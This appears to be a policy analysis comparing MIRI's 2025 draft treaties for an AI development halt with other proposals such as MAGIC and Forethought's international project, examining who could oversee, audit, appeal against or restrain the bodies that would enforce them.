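Even if the defenders' estimates are right, they do not justify leaving out checks that a draft could include. In the table, better supervision cuts the risk under a halt from 2 percent to 1 percent, and the 5 percent risk of a race does not affect whether that improvement is worth making. To justify leaving out a check, a drafter has to show that it would do harm, for example by making enforcement too slow.

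In an interview with AXRP, Davidson said that a single, very carefully designed government-run AI project could probably reduce the risk of a coup, because companies and presidents currently face so few constraints, but that several regulated projects would probably reduce it further. MIRI would reject that alternative, since any of the projects might build an AI that nobody can control. Davidson's reasoning still applies to a choice between two versions of a halt, because being better than a very poor status quo is a low standard.

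Forethought is also wary of centralisation. If one project had a large lead, outsiders would lack the expertise to check its systems for secret loyalties. The project would have no competitors pushing it to share its best capabilities, and a hidden flaw could spread to every government system that relied on it. Forethought would support centralisation only if it were necessary to reduce other risks. It would then demand formal rules on the use of AI and a structure that stops any one official from deciding too much alone. It would also demand oversight by legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries.

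Forethought wrote this for projects that build frontier AI, so not all of it applies to MIRI's technical body, which would mostly inspect other people's computers. The demand for outside oversight still applies, because an inspectorate can favour one country or hide its mistakes even without owning a superintelligence. A court or an independent group of states could help expose either.

A halt would give countries more time, but they would still need these checks. Davidson thinks the danger of an AI-enabled coup could emerge and be decided within a single four-year term, before voters could respond, so a delay would be valuable. But the technical body would begin work at the start of the delay, while the institutions meant to prevent abuse might come years later. MIRI says the "breathing room" would help countries coordinate, protect critical infrastructure and research safe AI. That work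 should include supervising the body that enforces the halt from the first day.

### Safeguards on governments or on the body

Scher and colleagues offer multilateral controls, narrow authority and transparency as safeguards for cases where "domestic implementation expands the government's power". They write that such safeguards could probably be put in place, but they don't make them a condition of the agreement. Their precedents are also domestic, namely the US government's existing extensive surveillance, export controls, inspections of nuclear facilities and restrictions on publishing nuclear research.

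Domestic safeguards would still help, because the agreement relies heavily on national agencies to search for hidden chips and punish researchers who break the rules. Limits on these agencies' powers would protect many people, though the protection would be weakest where courts and legislatures already have little independence. Davidson considers China and Russia especially vulnerable to AI-enabled entrenchment because their leaders already have so much power, and China would be one of the two founding members of the Executive Council.

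National safeguards also do little about decisions made above the national level. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. If the government had not dropped the case, the Supreme Court might have decided whether American restrictions on nuclear information violated free speech. Under MIRI's draft, a researcher might persuade a national court that an agency had behaved unlawfully, but the court could not change the international definition of banned research that the agency was enforcing.

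The governing body would need its own versions of the three safeguards, and the draft contains only part of what they would require. Control is multilateral only in that the US and Chinese governments must agree on major decisions. The body's authority is less narrow, since it can propose changes to the training limits and to the boundaries of restricted research. Most of its information goes to the two governments, not the public. According to MIRI, the details of the body's tests on new models would stay secret unless the Director-General decided that releasing them was necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. Those tests would help set the training limits, so the Director-General would control much of the evidence outsiders need to judge whether a limit is justified.

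### A sketch with exact numbers

MIRI also answers that the November draft, like the September one, is only a sketch. Scher and colleagues call it an illustrative example, describe many of its numbers as guesses and leave much of the detail to later annexes. They expect governments to negotiate the real text with expert help, perhaps as several separate agreements. No one could reasonably expect a small nonprofit to write the full rules of an international organisation.

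But the sketch is far more exact about what states must do than about how anyone would supervise the body. It converts the 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters into 15,840 trillion operations per second. Chips in different places count as a cluster if the connections between them exceed 25 gigabits per second. States must give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

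Some rules for the body are equally precise. The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and emergency changes to the limits expire after thirty days unless the council approves them. But the central duty of supervision is stated only in general terms, as an instruction that the council "provides oversight". The council must also review each Protective Action, but it has no deadline for finishing.

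The notes about future annexes are similarly unbalanced. Scher and colleagues use them to flag several unfinished technical details, including the definition of an AI chip, the monitoring of training runs and the paperwork for destroying old hardware. The articles on the coalition's organs, on disputes and on the use of force contain no such note. A line calling for an annex on audits and appeals would have shown that the drafters saw the gap and meant negotiators to fill it.

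Oversight provisions are no harder to draft than training limits. A training limit depends on how much computation a dangerous AI needs, which nobody knows and which changes as algorithms improve. Drafting a right to appeal to someone other than the inspector doesn't require that estimate. The drafters could have proposed such a right and marked it as a guess, as they did with the numbers in the training limits.

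Scher and colleagues defend leaving out details by citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the specifics of inspections to agreements between each country and the IAEA. But by their own account, the IAEA's founding statute dates from 1956 and the treaty came into force in 1970, so the agency already had a statute when states agreed to give it this work. MIRI's draft creates its own inspectorate and gives it its powers in the same document, so no earlier statute supplies the missing rules.

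Scher and colleagues want measures prepared for "negotiation and rapid adoption" once world leaders are ready to act. Leaders who adopted a text quickly during a crisis might keep much of the sketch's structure, and the two governments that would control the Executive Council would have little reason to add limits on themselves. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have an interest in strong protections while they don't yet know who will be in a position to seize power. The American and Chinese governments would probably accept checks more easily before either knew who would run the technical body, or who would govern the other country when that body began work.

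## What the two 2025 MIRI drafts say about checks on the governing body

MIRI's September and November 2025 drafts set the same training limits and share much of their wording. They differ mainly in who controls the body that enforces the rules, and that change affected almost every check on the body.

### From an agency to a coalition

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the September version, would create an agency with three organs. Each member state has one vote in a conference, which sets overall policy, adopts and oversees the budget, and elects ten of the fifteen members of an Executive Council. The permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold the other five seats. Elected members serve two-year terms, and half of their seats come up for election each year. The council appoints a Director-General,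 who runs a technical secretariat of inspectors and specialists.

The version that Scher and colleagues released on 18 November has no conference. Its council starts with two members, the United States and China. They decide by consensus, and either can veto what the Coalition Technical Body does. They may invite other countries to join discussions and see sensitive information, but not to vote. The council can add members, but the draft includes no procedure or criteria for admitting them.

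The drafters say they wanted to move away from a highly centralised international authority. In the new design, the central body helps states coordinate, while the United States, China and perhaps a few other leading members do most of the verification using their existing intelligence services. Scher and colleagues add that a small council can change the rules quickly, and that no agreement would work without both the United States and China.

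This explains why national inspectors replaced the agency's own. It doesn't explain why the November draft dropped the conference, since member states can adopt a budget or elect a council no matter who carries out the inspections. The November council can also limit the world's annual production of AI chips and remotely switch off chips if nobody can verify what they are doing. The September draft contains neither power. The November draft makes the secretariat less independent, but it also concentrates control in two governments.

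Two later versions keep this design and add no checks. MIRI's May 2026 summary has the same council, vetoes and amendment rule, and describes the council as consisting "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the two countries. The July 2026 version by Scher and colleagues leaves out the draft articles and refers readers to the November paper for them.

The table applies the five questions to both drafts.

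| Question | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the head? | Two-thirds of a 15-member council | The United States and China together |
| Who can overrule a decision? | A majority of the council | The United States or China alone |
| Who outside the council can complain or appeal? | Member states can appeal excessive delays in approving training; researchers can ask for changes to research limits | Nobody can appeal; researchers can ask for changes to research limits |
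| What must the body publish or submit to audit? | No outside audit, but all members oversee the budget and see the evidence when the agency finds a training violation | No outside audit; the United States and China receive all the body's information |
| What limits the use of force, or of AI the body holds? | Council review by majority, with a report to all members; model owners control other states' access to their models | Council review by consensus; the same rule on access to models |

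### How many votes it takes to stop the body

The voting rules decide how much these checks are worth. The figures for September assume that all fifteen council members vote.

| Decision | September council | November council |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a challenge inspection | 8 votes | Both members |
| Keep an emergency rule change after 30 days | 8 votes | Both members |
| Exempt a project from the training limits | 10 votes | The technical body decides, but either member can veto |
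| Remove the Director-General | 10 votes | Both members |
| Amend the treaty | Acceptance by every member state | Both members |

The September draft requires ten of fifteen votes to remove a Director-General, so any six members can block a removal. The five permanent members would need at least one elected member to join them to do this. The ten elected members, voting together, could dismiss a Director-General whom all five permanent members supported. On the UN Security Council, by contrast, a single permanent member can block a substantive decision.

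Attendance could change these numbers. The council needs ten members present to act, and MIRI's *Article III*, which contains the voting rules, doesn't specify whether "two-thirds" refers to all members or only to those who vote. If it means only those who vote, seven votes could remove the Director-General at a meeting of ten. Six members could also stop the council from acting by staying away. The five permanent members couldn't do this alone, because the other ten would be enough for the council to act.

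The conference cannot dismiss the Director-General, but it can change the council's membership. Suppose the ten elected members protect a Director-General whom the five permanent members want to remove. At the next annual election, the conference can replace five of the ten, and the new members and the permanent five together have exactly the ten votes needed for dismissal. If even one permanent member sides with the Director-General, the conference needs a second election, which could take up to another year. The conference could act sooner by refusing to adopt the budget, but that would also stop the inspections.

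In the November draft, a recall is a council decision, so it presumably needs both governments' consent, and either could keep a Director-General in office until the four-year term ends. Reappointment also needs both, so neither can impose a second term. The veto makes up for much of this. If China protected a biased Director-General, the United States could still cancel that person's decisions one at a time. But it couldn't use the veto against a failure to act. If a Director-General quietly neglected to look into Chinese chip purchases, the United States would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies. The draft guarantees that both countries may run such independent checks. Other members may also gather intelligence, but few could do it as well as China or the United States.

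If the November council were enlarged to five members and the new ones received the same rights, each government could cancel the technical body's decisions, which would make overreach harder. But each could also protect a bad Director-General, and any reform would need all five to agree.

Under the September draft, all members pay towards the budget on a scale based on UN contributions, and all of them vote on it. The November draft limits both paying and deciding to the council's members. That is fair to taxpayers elsewhere, but it removes the most familiar way for smaller countries to influence an international organisation.

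Both drafts also let the Director-General create and disband the secretariat's technical divisions. One of these, Legal and Compliance, is the only unit whose name suggests that it would check whether the body obeys its own rules. Neither draft describes its duties or protects it from the Director-General, the official it would most need to restrain. The Director-General could abolish it without prior approval, though the November council could veto the decision and the September council could presumably forbid it as part of its general oversight.

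### Limits on training approvals, inspectors and research bans

The November draft places limits on the people who exercise the body's powers, and several of these improve on the September draft. The limits work best against misconduct by individual staff.

The November draft bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices away from a training facility, while the September draft has only a more general duty to guard against copying and disclosure. Both drafts require logs of who has looked at training data. For a challenge inspection, both the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection must approve the team, so an accuser can't fill it with its own spies. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. This limit protects large countries better than small ones, since all 20 could take place at a small country's only data centre. The council could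 raise the limit with eight votes under the September draft, or if both members agreed under the November draft.

The research controls also became milder. The September draft restricts any improvement in the methods used to build frontier models and all research into AI other than machine learning. It also suggests monitoring the whereabouts of researchers who have worked in restricted fields. Scher and colleagues restrict only research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and they dropped the reference to whereabouts. A researcher's home country may now oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. These changes make it harder for the body to justify controls on harmless work.

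The two 2025 MIRI drafts don't prevent the governing body from expanding its mandate, because the body's Research Controls division can redefine restricted research. In the November draft, each member state has a representative in this division, and countries outside the council have no guaranteed place in any other organ of the coalition. But the draft contains no voting rule for the division, and the technical body can change its boundaries unless the council vetoes the change.

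The November rules for approving training runs are worse for outsiders than the September rules, which contain the only right of appeal against the governing body in either draft. Under the September rules, the agency has 30 days to respond to a proposed run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the run may go ahead if it doesn't respond. The agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes, but the member state may appeal an excessive delay to the Director-General or the council. Refusals can't be appealed, and laboratories can't appeal at all. The Director-General is also in charge of the agency causing the delay.

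The November draft removes even that. One inspector representing the United States and one representing China must be at the facility and approve any run of this size in writing before it starts. Either may refuse or demand changes. Neither has to give reasons or meet a deadline, so an inspector can stop a run that the September rules would have allowed simply by doing nothing. Requiring both approvals makes it harder for one careless or corrupt official to let a dangerous run through. It also lets either government delay research by its rival or any third country without inventing a violation.

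These inspectors represent their governments, and the draft gives the Director-General no power to discipline them. If an American inspector leaked a Brazilian laboratory's code, Brazil would have to complain to the US government or to a council on which the United States has a veto.

The November draft requires both council members, the United States and China, to consent to a challenge inspection. Each could therefore refuse an inspection on its own territory, while any other member would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours if the two agreed. Under the September draft, the council could send inspectors to any member, including a permanent one, with eight votes. The November draft relies instead on the two powers spying on each other. That may well catch cheating by either one, but it gives a small country no protection if the two overlook each other's violations.

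The United States and China must also both approve any other member's purchase of the machines that make AI chips, so either could keep even a fully compliant country out of the chip industry. The agency in the September draft would decide such requests by assessing the risk that the buyer would divert the machines or leave the treaty.

### Who receives the information

The agency in the September draft must keep reports about declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation. If it finds one, it must give all member states enough information to judge whether a violation occurred. This is a useful check against wrongful enforcement because any member state, including those friendly to the accused, can examine the evidence.

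The November draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China, without filtering or withholding anything. Scher and colleagues think both countries will insist on reaching their own conclusions, and neither would have much reason to trust summaries from an international secretariat. Because reports on planned training runs include code and data, a company in a third country, such as France, would have to let the governments of its two largest foreign competitors receive its trade secrets, even if no one suspected it of anything. An inspector is not allowed to remove a disk, but the inspector's government can lawfully receive much of the same material through the technical body.

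Member states may not access models they didn't train unless the owner agrees, which limits the damage. But the governing body can demand copies of models during and after training and test them in its own facilities, and neither draft restricts what else it may do with them. Both drafts also let it rerun a company's computations to check that the company described them truthfully, so it might need a large computing cluster of its own. Neither draft assigns an independent inspector to monitor that cluster.

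The rule on sharing information also conflicts with the protection of informants. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese data centre to the technical body, the body would have to protect the engineer's identity, disclosing it only when strictly necessary, but also give the Chinese government all the information it received. A sensible lawyer would treat the engineer's identity as an exception, but the draft doesn't explicitly create one, and few engineers would want to rely on that interpretation. The September draft didn't have this conflict because it gave the agency no general duty to share its files.

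### Review of the use of force

Both drafts include safeguards against misuse of Protective Actions, such as sabotage or air strikes. A member state needs credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, and its action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the state must first try milder measures such as sanctions. It may not use the action as a pretext for regime change or for seizing territory or resources. It must also publish a statement that names its targets, explains the purpose and commits the state to stopping once certain conditions are met. It may publish this when the action begins or "as soon as security permits", so the public may learn the reasons only afterwards.

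Scher and colleagues argue that writing the use of force into the agreement lets them limit it, since states might otherwise use force without any agreed standard. The argument is reasonable, because the victim and other governments can judge an attack against a published standard.

The value of the standard depends on who applies it, which in both drafts is the Executive Council. The council reviews each action and can punish the attacker if it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. It can impose extra monitoring, require the surrender of hardware or call for sanctions. The September draft also requires it to report to the conference. A finding against the attacker needs a majority, or eight votes if all fifteen members vote. The United States would have one vote on an American attack, and no veto. Even if all five permanent members defended the attack, eight of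 the ten elected members could find against it.

The November council also reviews the action, but the draft doesn't state how the council reaches its finding. The draft requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions and doesn't define the word, so a council member could probably block a finding against its own Protective Action. Even if a review didn't count as proactive and a majority could decide it, a council of two would split one to one. Neither draft requires a member to step aside when the council judges that member's conduct.

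A Protective Action must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased. If the technical body issues that certificate, its decision can be vetoed like any other, so a council member could apparently veto the certificate that would require it to stop bombing. The attack must also end if the country under attack has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the relevant chips, but this doesn't help a country that never broke the rules and wants to keep its chips.

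Member states agree not to retaliate or impose sanctions over an action that meets the treaty's requirements. If the council can't reach a finding, a victim may not know whether it is free to respond. The victim could raise the misuse of force as a dispute, but the same council decides disputes that the two sides can't settle.

The corresponding passage in the September draft requires an attack to stop once "AIAI" verifies that the threat is gone, but no organisation of that name appears anywhere else in the draft. This mistake shows how early the draft was, and the November draft corrects it. The missing voting rule is a more important defect, because such a rule would determine whether the review can restrain the two countries most able to use force.

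### Complaints by companies, researchers and staff

Under either draft, a weather bureau whose computers the inspectors had wrongly shut down would have no court, independent panel or ombudsman to appeal to, and no right to a hearing. Its government could raise the matter, but the dispute procedure deals with complaints by one member state about another, so it doesn't clearly cover a complaint that the technical body made a mistake. The government could also ask the council to use its general power of oversight, which under the November draft would mean persuading the United States or China to use its veto.

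The dispute article draws partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for referral to the International Court of Justice, where states can bring cases against each other. The commentary mentions such referral, but the article itself doesn't. A referral clause wouldn't help the weather bureau directly, since private organisations and government departments can't sue in that court, but it would let the bureau's government take a dispute to a judge outside the council.

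Researchers have slightly more protection. They can ask the Research Controls division where the boundaries of restricted research lie, and it must respond. They can also ask it to change those boundaries. This would help a scientist who didn't know whether a project was legal, and it might correct a badly worded ban. But the division that drew the boundaries would judge any request to change them, and the researcher couldn't appeal a refusal to anyone else.

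Both drafts include a comparatively long whistleblower article, which protects people who report violations, and their families, from dismissal, prosecution and violence. Member states must offer them asylum, and confidentiality agreements can't be used to silence them. The examples of what they might report are all offences by states or companies: hidden chips, secret data centres, prohibited training or research, and false declarations.

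Neither draft expressly covers staff who report misconduct inside the governing body. Some would probably be protected anyway. An inspector who steals data breaks a rule of the agreement, so a colleague who reports the theft is reporting a violation. A clerk who notices that the Director-General always approves exemptions for one country is in a weaker position, because favouritism may not break any rule. The clerk would also have to report it to the coalition or to a member state. The duty not to retaliate binds member states but doesn't mention the technical body as an employer.

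Neither draft provides for an outside auditor to examine the body's accounts or decisions. In the September draft, the conference oversees the budget and could at least ask questions when doing so. In the November draft, all member states may attend a review conference every three years to assess how the agreement is working, but the conference has no power to order changes or demand documents.

### Who can rewrite the limits

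Checks on the governing body give little protection if the governments that control it can remove them. Under the September draft, any member state may propose an amendment, but a third of members must support considering it, and it takes effect only if every member accepts it. If the council recommends the amendment, silence for 90 days counts as acceptance, but a single objection still defeats it. Two powerful governments therefore couldn't abolish the limit on inspections or give themselves more votes unless every other member accepted the change.

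The unanimity rule would let one government that benefited from the lack of an appeals panel block its creation permanently, even if experience showed that the agency needed one. Only the more detailed rules in the annexes would be easier to change, as the conference can revise those on the council's recommendation. The difficulty of adding checks later makes it more important to include the main ones at the start.

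Under the November draft, the council can amend the agreement by itself. It must circulate and explain each proposal, but it may ignore other members' suggestions. Once the United States and China agree, the amendment takes effect for everyone. The two countries could therefore remove the ban on taking data from training facilities, the cap on inspections or the review of Protective Actions. A member that objected could leave only by giving up its large chip clusters, so the threat of leaving would be weak.

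The commentary on this article doesn't match its text. Scher and colleagues write that major revisions must meet a high bar and need "substantial support from the parties", but under the article two governments are enough. The commentary would fit the September rule much better. Requiring consensus does protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, as the drafters say. They also worry that overzealous people might impose misguided restrictions on the public, and consensus between two governments guards against that only if at least one of them objects.

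### An unjustified cut in the training limit

Both drafts let the Director-General immediately change the training limits, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. Suppose a Director-General uses this power to cut the maximum size of a training run from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP without good reason. At the pace Scher and colleagues assume, algorithmic progress would take about two years to make a tenfold cut necessary. An overnight cut should therefore need strong evidence, but neither draft requires the Director-General to publish any.

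The cut could do harm quickly. For example, a laboratory in Brazil might be training a translation model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP on 100 H100 chips, worth about $3 million. By the drafters' estimates of computing speed, the run would take about 58 days. If the cut took effect during that time, a run that had been legal with approval would be above the limit the next day. Neither draft has a rule for runs that are already under way, so the laboratory couldn't be sure that its earlier approval still counted. If it started a similar run without authorisation, under the treaty it would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, which could expose it to Protective Actions.

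Under the September draft, the council must first try to reach consensus. If it has not done so within 24 hours, it votes, and the cut stands only if a majority of the members present and voting approve it. This takes eight votes at a full meeting, or six if only ten members attend and all of them vote. The defaults favour the laboratory, because a tie defeats the cut and so does a failure to approve it within 30 days.

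The draft doesn't specify when the 24 hours begin, or whether anyone must convene the council immediately. It also says emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days", so a Director-General could argue that the cut stands for the full thirty days even if the council rejects it on the second day. The better reading is that a rejection ends the cut, but the draft doesn't state this explicitly.

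Neither draft forbids the Director-General from announcing the same cut again on day 31, which is a larger gap. Suppose nine members of the September council oppose the cut and six support the Director-General. The nine can reject it every time, but they are one vote short of the ten needed for a recall. If each cut lasts 30 days, the Director-General could keep the lower limit in place all year with about a dozen announcements. The conference could replace some of the six at its next election, if they hold elected seats, or it could hold a special session and use the budget to apply pressure, but the laboratory would have lost months by then. A ban on repeating a rejected emergency change would close the gap without slowing the response to a real emergency.

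The November draft handles a rogue Director-General better than the September draft, because either the United States or China can block an emergency cut alone, whereas opponents under the September draft need to deny it a majority. Each of the two countries can veto the technical body's decisions, and on the most natural reading this includes emergency changes from the first day. If the "thirty days" instead guaranteed that the cut stayed in force for a month, even they would have to wait. After 30 days the cut needs the approval of both, and each can cancel any attempt to repeat it.

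However, the November draft leaves a way around the 30-day limit. Another provision lets the technical body change definitions and methods without the council's approval, though the council can veto the changes. If the Director-General made the cut as an ordinary change, it might last indefinitely as long as neither government objected. The September draft requires a majority vote for ordinary changes too, so they could never take effect just because the council didn't object.

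The November draft's protection disappears if both governments favor the cut, perhaps because it would slow down competitors elsewhere. The technical body could then exempt American and Chinese projects that the Director-General considered safe, as long as neither government vetoed the other's exemption. Under the September draft, the two countries would need six more votes to pass the cut at a full meeting, and eight more to reach the ten of fifteen required for the exemptions.

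Under the September draft, Brazil could win a seat on the council, and even without one it would vote in the conference that elects most of the council's members. Under the November draft, it could ask the two governments to reconsider and raise the subject at the next review conference, which might be three years away. Neither draft lets the laboratory itself demand the evidence for the cut, contest the cut before anyone independent or claim compensation for the time its chips were idle.

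## How other blueprints would check the bodies they create

Most other blueprints are shorter and vaguer than MIRI's drafts, but a few contain checks that MIRI left out. Some blueprints would create a body that only caps or forbids AI development. Others would create one that also builds advanced AI, which makes abuse more dangerous and weakens some of the usual remedies.

### An agency with powers but no rules

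The 2023 treaty by Miotti and the researcher Akash Wasil leaves open who would enforce it. In Article VI, states promise only to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency. That could explain why the treaty has no rules on who would run the agency, could dismiss its head or would audit it.

But the same article already defines much of what the agency could do. The agency would adjust both of the treaty's training limits, and it could lift the ban on larger training runs if it had compelling evidence that "they are able to safely build and deploy" human-level AI and superintelligence. "They" apparently means the agency's own staff, so the agency would judge whether it was ready to build what states must forbid to everyone else, and the treaty doesn't require anyone outside the agency to confirm that judgment.

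The article also makes the agency, which people usually think of as an inspectorate, responsible for research on highly powerful AI to learn how to control it. Article II requires every state to prohibit systems above the limit and makes no exception for the agency, so a lawyer could argue that the limit also applies to the agency's experiments. That would restrain the agency very little, because it could raise the limit.

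Member states would keep some influence by meeting in Geneva at least once a year to review the main training limit and how the treaty is working. But the treaty contains no voting rule for these meetings and doesn't specify whose limit applies if the states and the agency disagree. According to the treaty's summary, the meetings would discuss the agency's findings, but the article itself doesn't require the agency to submit any.

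The dispute article covers only disagreements between states, which they must settle by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. It gives states and companies no procedure for complaints against the agency. The treaty protects people who report unlawful or dangerous AI development to the state where it happens or to a trusted international agency. This might cover a scientist who works for the agency and is alarmed by its experiments, but the most obvious international agency to report to would be the agency itself.

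The treaty's most effective check is the right to leave. A state may withdraw on six months' notice if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Unlike MIRI's November draft, the treaty doesn't require a departing state to give up its chips. An agency that feared an American withdrawal would treat American companies carefully, but it would have much less reason to worry about losing a small country such as Uruguay.

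In the discussion of *A Narrow Path*, the later plan that Miotti co-wrote, a reader suggested letting the regulator shut down a model in an emergency and letting companies sue it for damages if the shutdown was needless. The 2023 treaty and both MIRI drafts lack this right to sue. *A Narrow Path* would instead call on a developer or a computing provider to shut down the model, and the reader worried that companies would hesitate because a shutdown costs them money. Under the reader's proposal, the court case would follow the shutdown, so the regulator could act quickly but would be liable for its mistakes. An international regulator would first need a court with the power to hear such claims.

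### National institutes instead of an agency

Scholefield and colleagues would avoid a powerful central agency. Their conditional treaty would rely on government AI safety institutes, which Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, France, Canada and the European Union had by 2025. The institutes would set and revise the computing threshold and test models above it during training. If they judged a model's risk unacceptable, states would have to pause its development.

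This arrangement separates those who make a finding from those who enforce it. A company in a country with independent courts could probably sue its own government over the pause, which is more recourse than it would have against an international secretariat. The paper isn't entirely consistent about who enforces a pause, since its abstract gives the institutes the authority to pause development but its recommendations leave enforcement to states.

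Scholefield and colleagues also reject any exemption for an international research laboratory, so no organisation could build AI that their treaty forbids to others. They would also split auditing between government institutes, which would examine the inner workings of models, and accredited private firms, which could check a developer's security and management. This would limit how many of a company's secrets any one auditor learns.

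Dominant states could still abuse the system. The most intrusive tests require security clearances and close access to the model, so an institute might be able to run them only on models from its own country. The other institutes would then have to accept its results. An American institute could be lenient with American companies, and a foreign government would have trouble proving it. The recommendations contain no rule for settling disagreements between institutes about a model or the threshold.

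They also contain no appeal against an institute's finding, although the paper explains at length how unreliable the tests are. Small changes to a prompt can significantly change a model's results. Luca Righetti, a researcher the paper cites, points out that a model that can answer biology questions can't necessarily help an amateur make a weapon. But under the treaty, the institutes must be convinced that a model is safe enough, so any doubt counts against the developer. A company that failed a disputed test would have no independent panel to ask for a retest.

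The same paper describes a design by Robert Trager and others in which an international organisation would certify states instead of companies. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A mistaken or biased certification decision could therefore harm a country's whole AI industry, including companies that had followed every rule.

The paper's survey of the literature also supports the critics. It sorts the proposals published since 2023 by their risk thresholds, their rules for developers and the type of agreement they recommend, then discusses scientific consensus, standards, auditing, verification and incentives. None of its headings covers supervision of the institutions that would regulate AI. Scholefield and colleagues didn't set out to study such supervision, so the gap is only suggestive. But if the proposals had contained much on the subject,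 a survey this thorough would probably have given it a heading.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, one of the proposals in the survey, does better. It includes globally legitimate decision-making among its aims and suggests "an adjudication mechanism to settle disputes", but leaves most of the detail to later protocols. The mechanism could help a wrongly accused laboratory only if those protocols let the adjudicator hear complaints against the governing body and let private organisations bring them.

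### Why a body that builds AI is harder to restrain

A body that only forbids AI development depends on its members' cooperation, but one that builds AI needs that cooperation less as its systems improve. Threatening to recall its scientists gives a government little leverage over a laboratory whose AI does their work. The threat to leave is also weaker, because the body would keep its models. The departing country would have nothing comparable, and may have spent years stopping its own companies from building it.

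Some people who favour a ban reject the exemption for an international laboratory altogether. One critic argued that if nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, an international laboratory doesn't know either. If the training limit is low enough that crossing it is certainly harmless, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects. If the limit is high enough that crossing it might be disastrous, the laboratory shouldn't cross it either. The critic was thinking of accidents, but the exemption also creates a monopoly that someone could abuse.

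### MAGIC has detailed security and almost no government

Hausenloy and colleagues describe their proposed laboratory's security in much more detail than its management. Scientists would work in separate compartments, pass strict background checks and accept monitoring of their private lives. They would sign non-disclosure agreements enforceable by imprisonment, and non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar projects after they left. MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries.

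These measures would make theft harder, but they would also protect a corrupt director. A scientist who discovered that the director was using a model to spy on a member government could go to prison for telling that government. The proposal contains no exception for people who report misconduct.

The proposal also does not explain how MAGIC would choose or dismiss its head, how member states would vote, or who could appeal against a decision. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's systems eventually to automate a large fraction of economic tasks. Members would share the benefits equitably through a mechanism that the proposal does not define. Whoever ran that mechanism could reward friendly governments and withhold benefits from unfriendly ones, so the voting rules would matter as much as the security of the building.

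The text contains the beginnings of a few checks. It mentions a monitoring agency that would make sure developers follow the best safety techniques, but gives it no powers and doesn't make it independent of MAGIC. It also requires MAGIC to stop building more capable models if it can't prove the existing ones safe, but MAGIC itself would apparently judge the proof.

A third idea is to replace the single site with a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Hausenloy and colleagues would consider this because one laboratory might innovate slowly. The network could be more useful than they suggest, since scientists at one laboratory would have the expertise to examine another's models and could expose abuse. They warn that it would also make security harder, so a designer would have to decide whether abuse or weaker security was the greater danger.

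The MAGIC proposal could have included a sentence on who can dismiss the director, even though it is a short concept paper that sets aside the laws and rules needed to enforce a ban. How a monopoly is governed isn't a detail of enforcement, and the paper is specific enough elsewhere to mention biometric locks.

*Taking control* (2023), another paper by Miotti and Wasil, goes further and presents MAGIC as a way for the world to have "democratic oversight" of very dangerous AI. Innovation would go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had determined that it would be safe and beneficial. But many world leaders came to power without a free election, and voters can't dismiss the experts. Their agreement might be a good safety test, but it wouldn't make the project democratic.

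*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) pays more attention to danger from inside the project and mentions "internal power grabs." The project's board would approve red lines on how much authority AI systems may have in research, and oversight would become stricter as AI sped the research up. These rules could stop a research director from quietly handing control to a model, but they would be much less useful against the board itself, which could approve looser red lines.

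### Forethought's votes and a gap in its treaty

Forethought published its proposal for an international AI project in January 2026. It prefers a coalition of democracies, partly because each member would fear the others and demand checks. It calls the proposal a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be proportional to equity, as in a company. The United States would hold 52 percent, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Countries that agreed not to train their own frontier models would share another 10 percent. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

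Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would have to persuade five of the other eight founders, and any four founders could block such a decision.

Forethought also drafted a treaty to put the proposal into effect. The treaty keeps the two-thirds vote but leaves out the founders' consent. This omission could give the United States complete control, because its share of the votes depends on who else holds voting equity.

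| Equity that carries votes | US share of the votes |
|---|---|
| All of it | 52% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% |
| Only the founders' equity | 77.6% |

The second row would apply if companies and individuals, who can't vote, bought the whole 23 percent. It might also apply on the project's first day, before anyone had bought any of that share. In either case, the United States would hold 52 of 77 voting points, slightly more than two-thirds, and could choose the company that builds AGI, deploy the model and amend the treaty without any ally's support. The third row would apply if the 10 percent for cooperating countries also carried no votes. The treaty leaves this unclear, because it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and some of these countries wouldn't be members.

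Restoring the rule that six of the nine founders must agree would solve the problem permanently, while counting unsold equity in the total would solve it only on the first day.

Even if the two-thirds rule worked as intended, it wouldn't cover some important powers. Members would need the project's approval to train a model above 10^27 FLOP, and the project could change that threshold. The treaty doesn't list either power as a major decision, so the United States could refuse a Japanese training run, or lower the threshold for everyone, with the simple majority it already has. Enforcing the treaty does count as a major decision, so the United States couldn't have another member punished without support from other members. But it could also block enforcement against itself, because it always holds more than a third of the votes.

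The project would promise cooperating countries not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. If a cooperating country believed the United States had broken this promise, it would face the same American block. It would have no court to turn to, and the project's members would decide whether that country still counted as cooperating.

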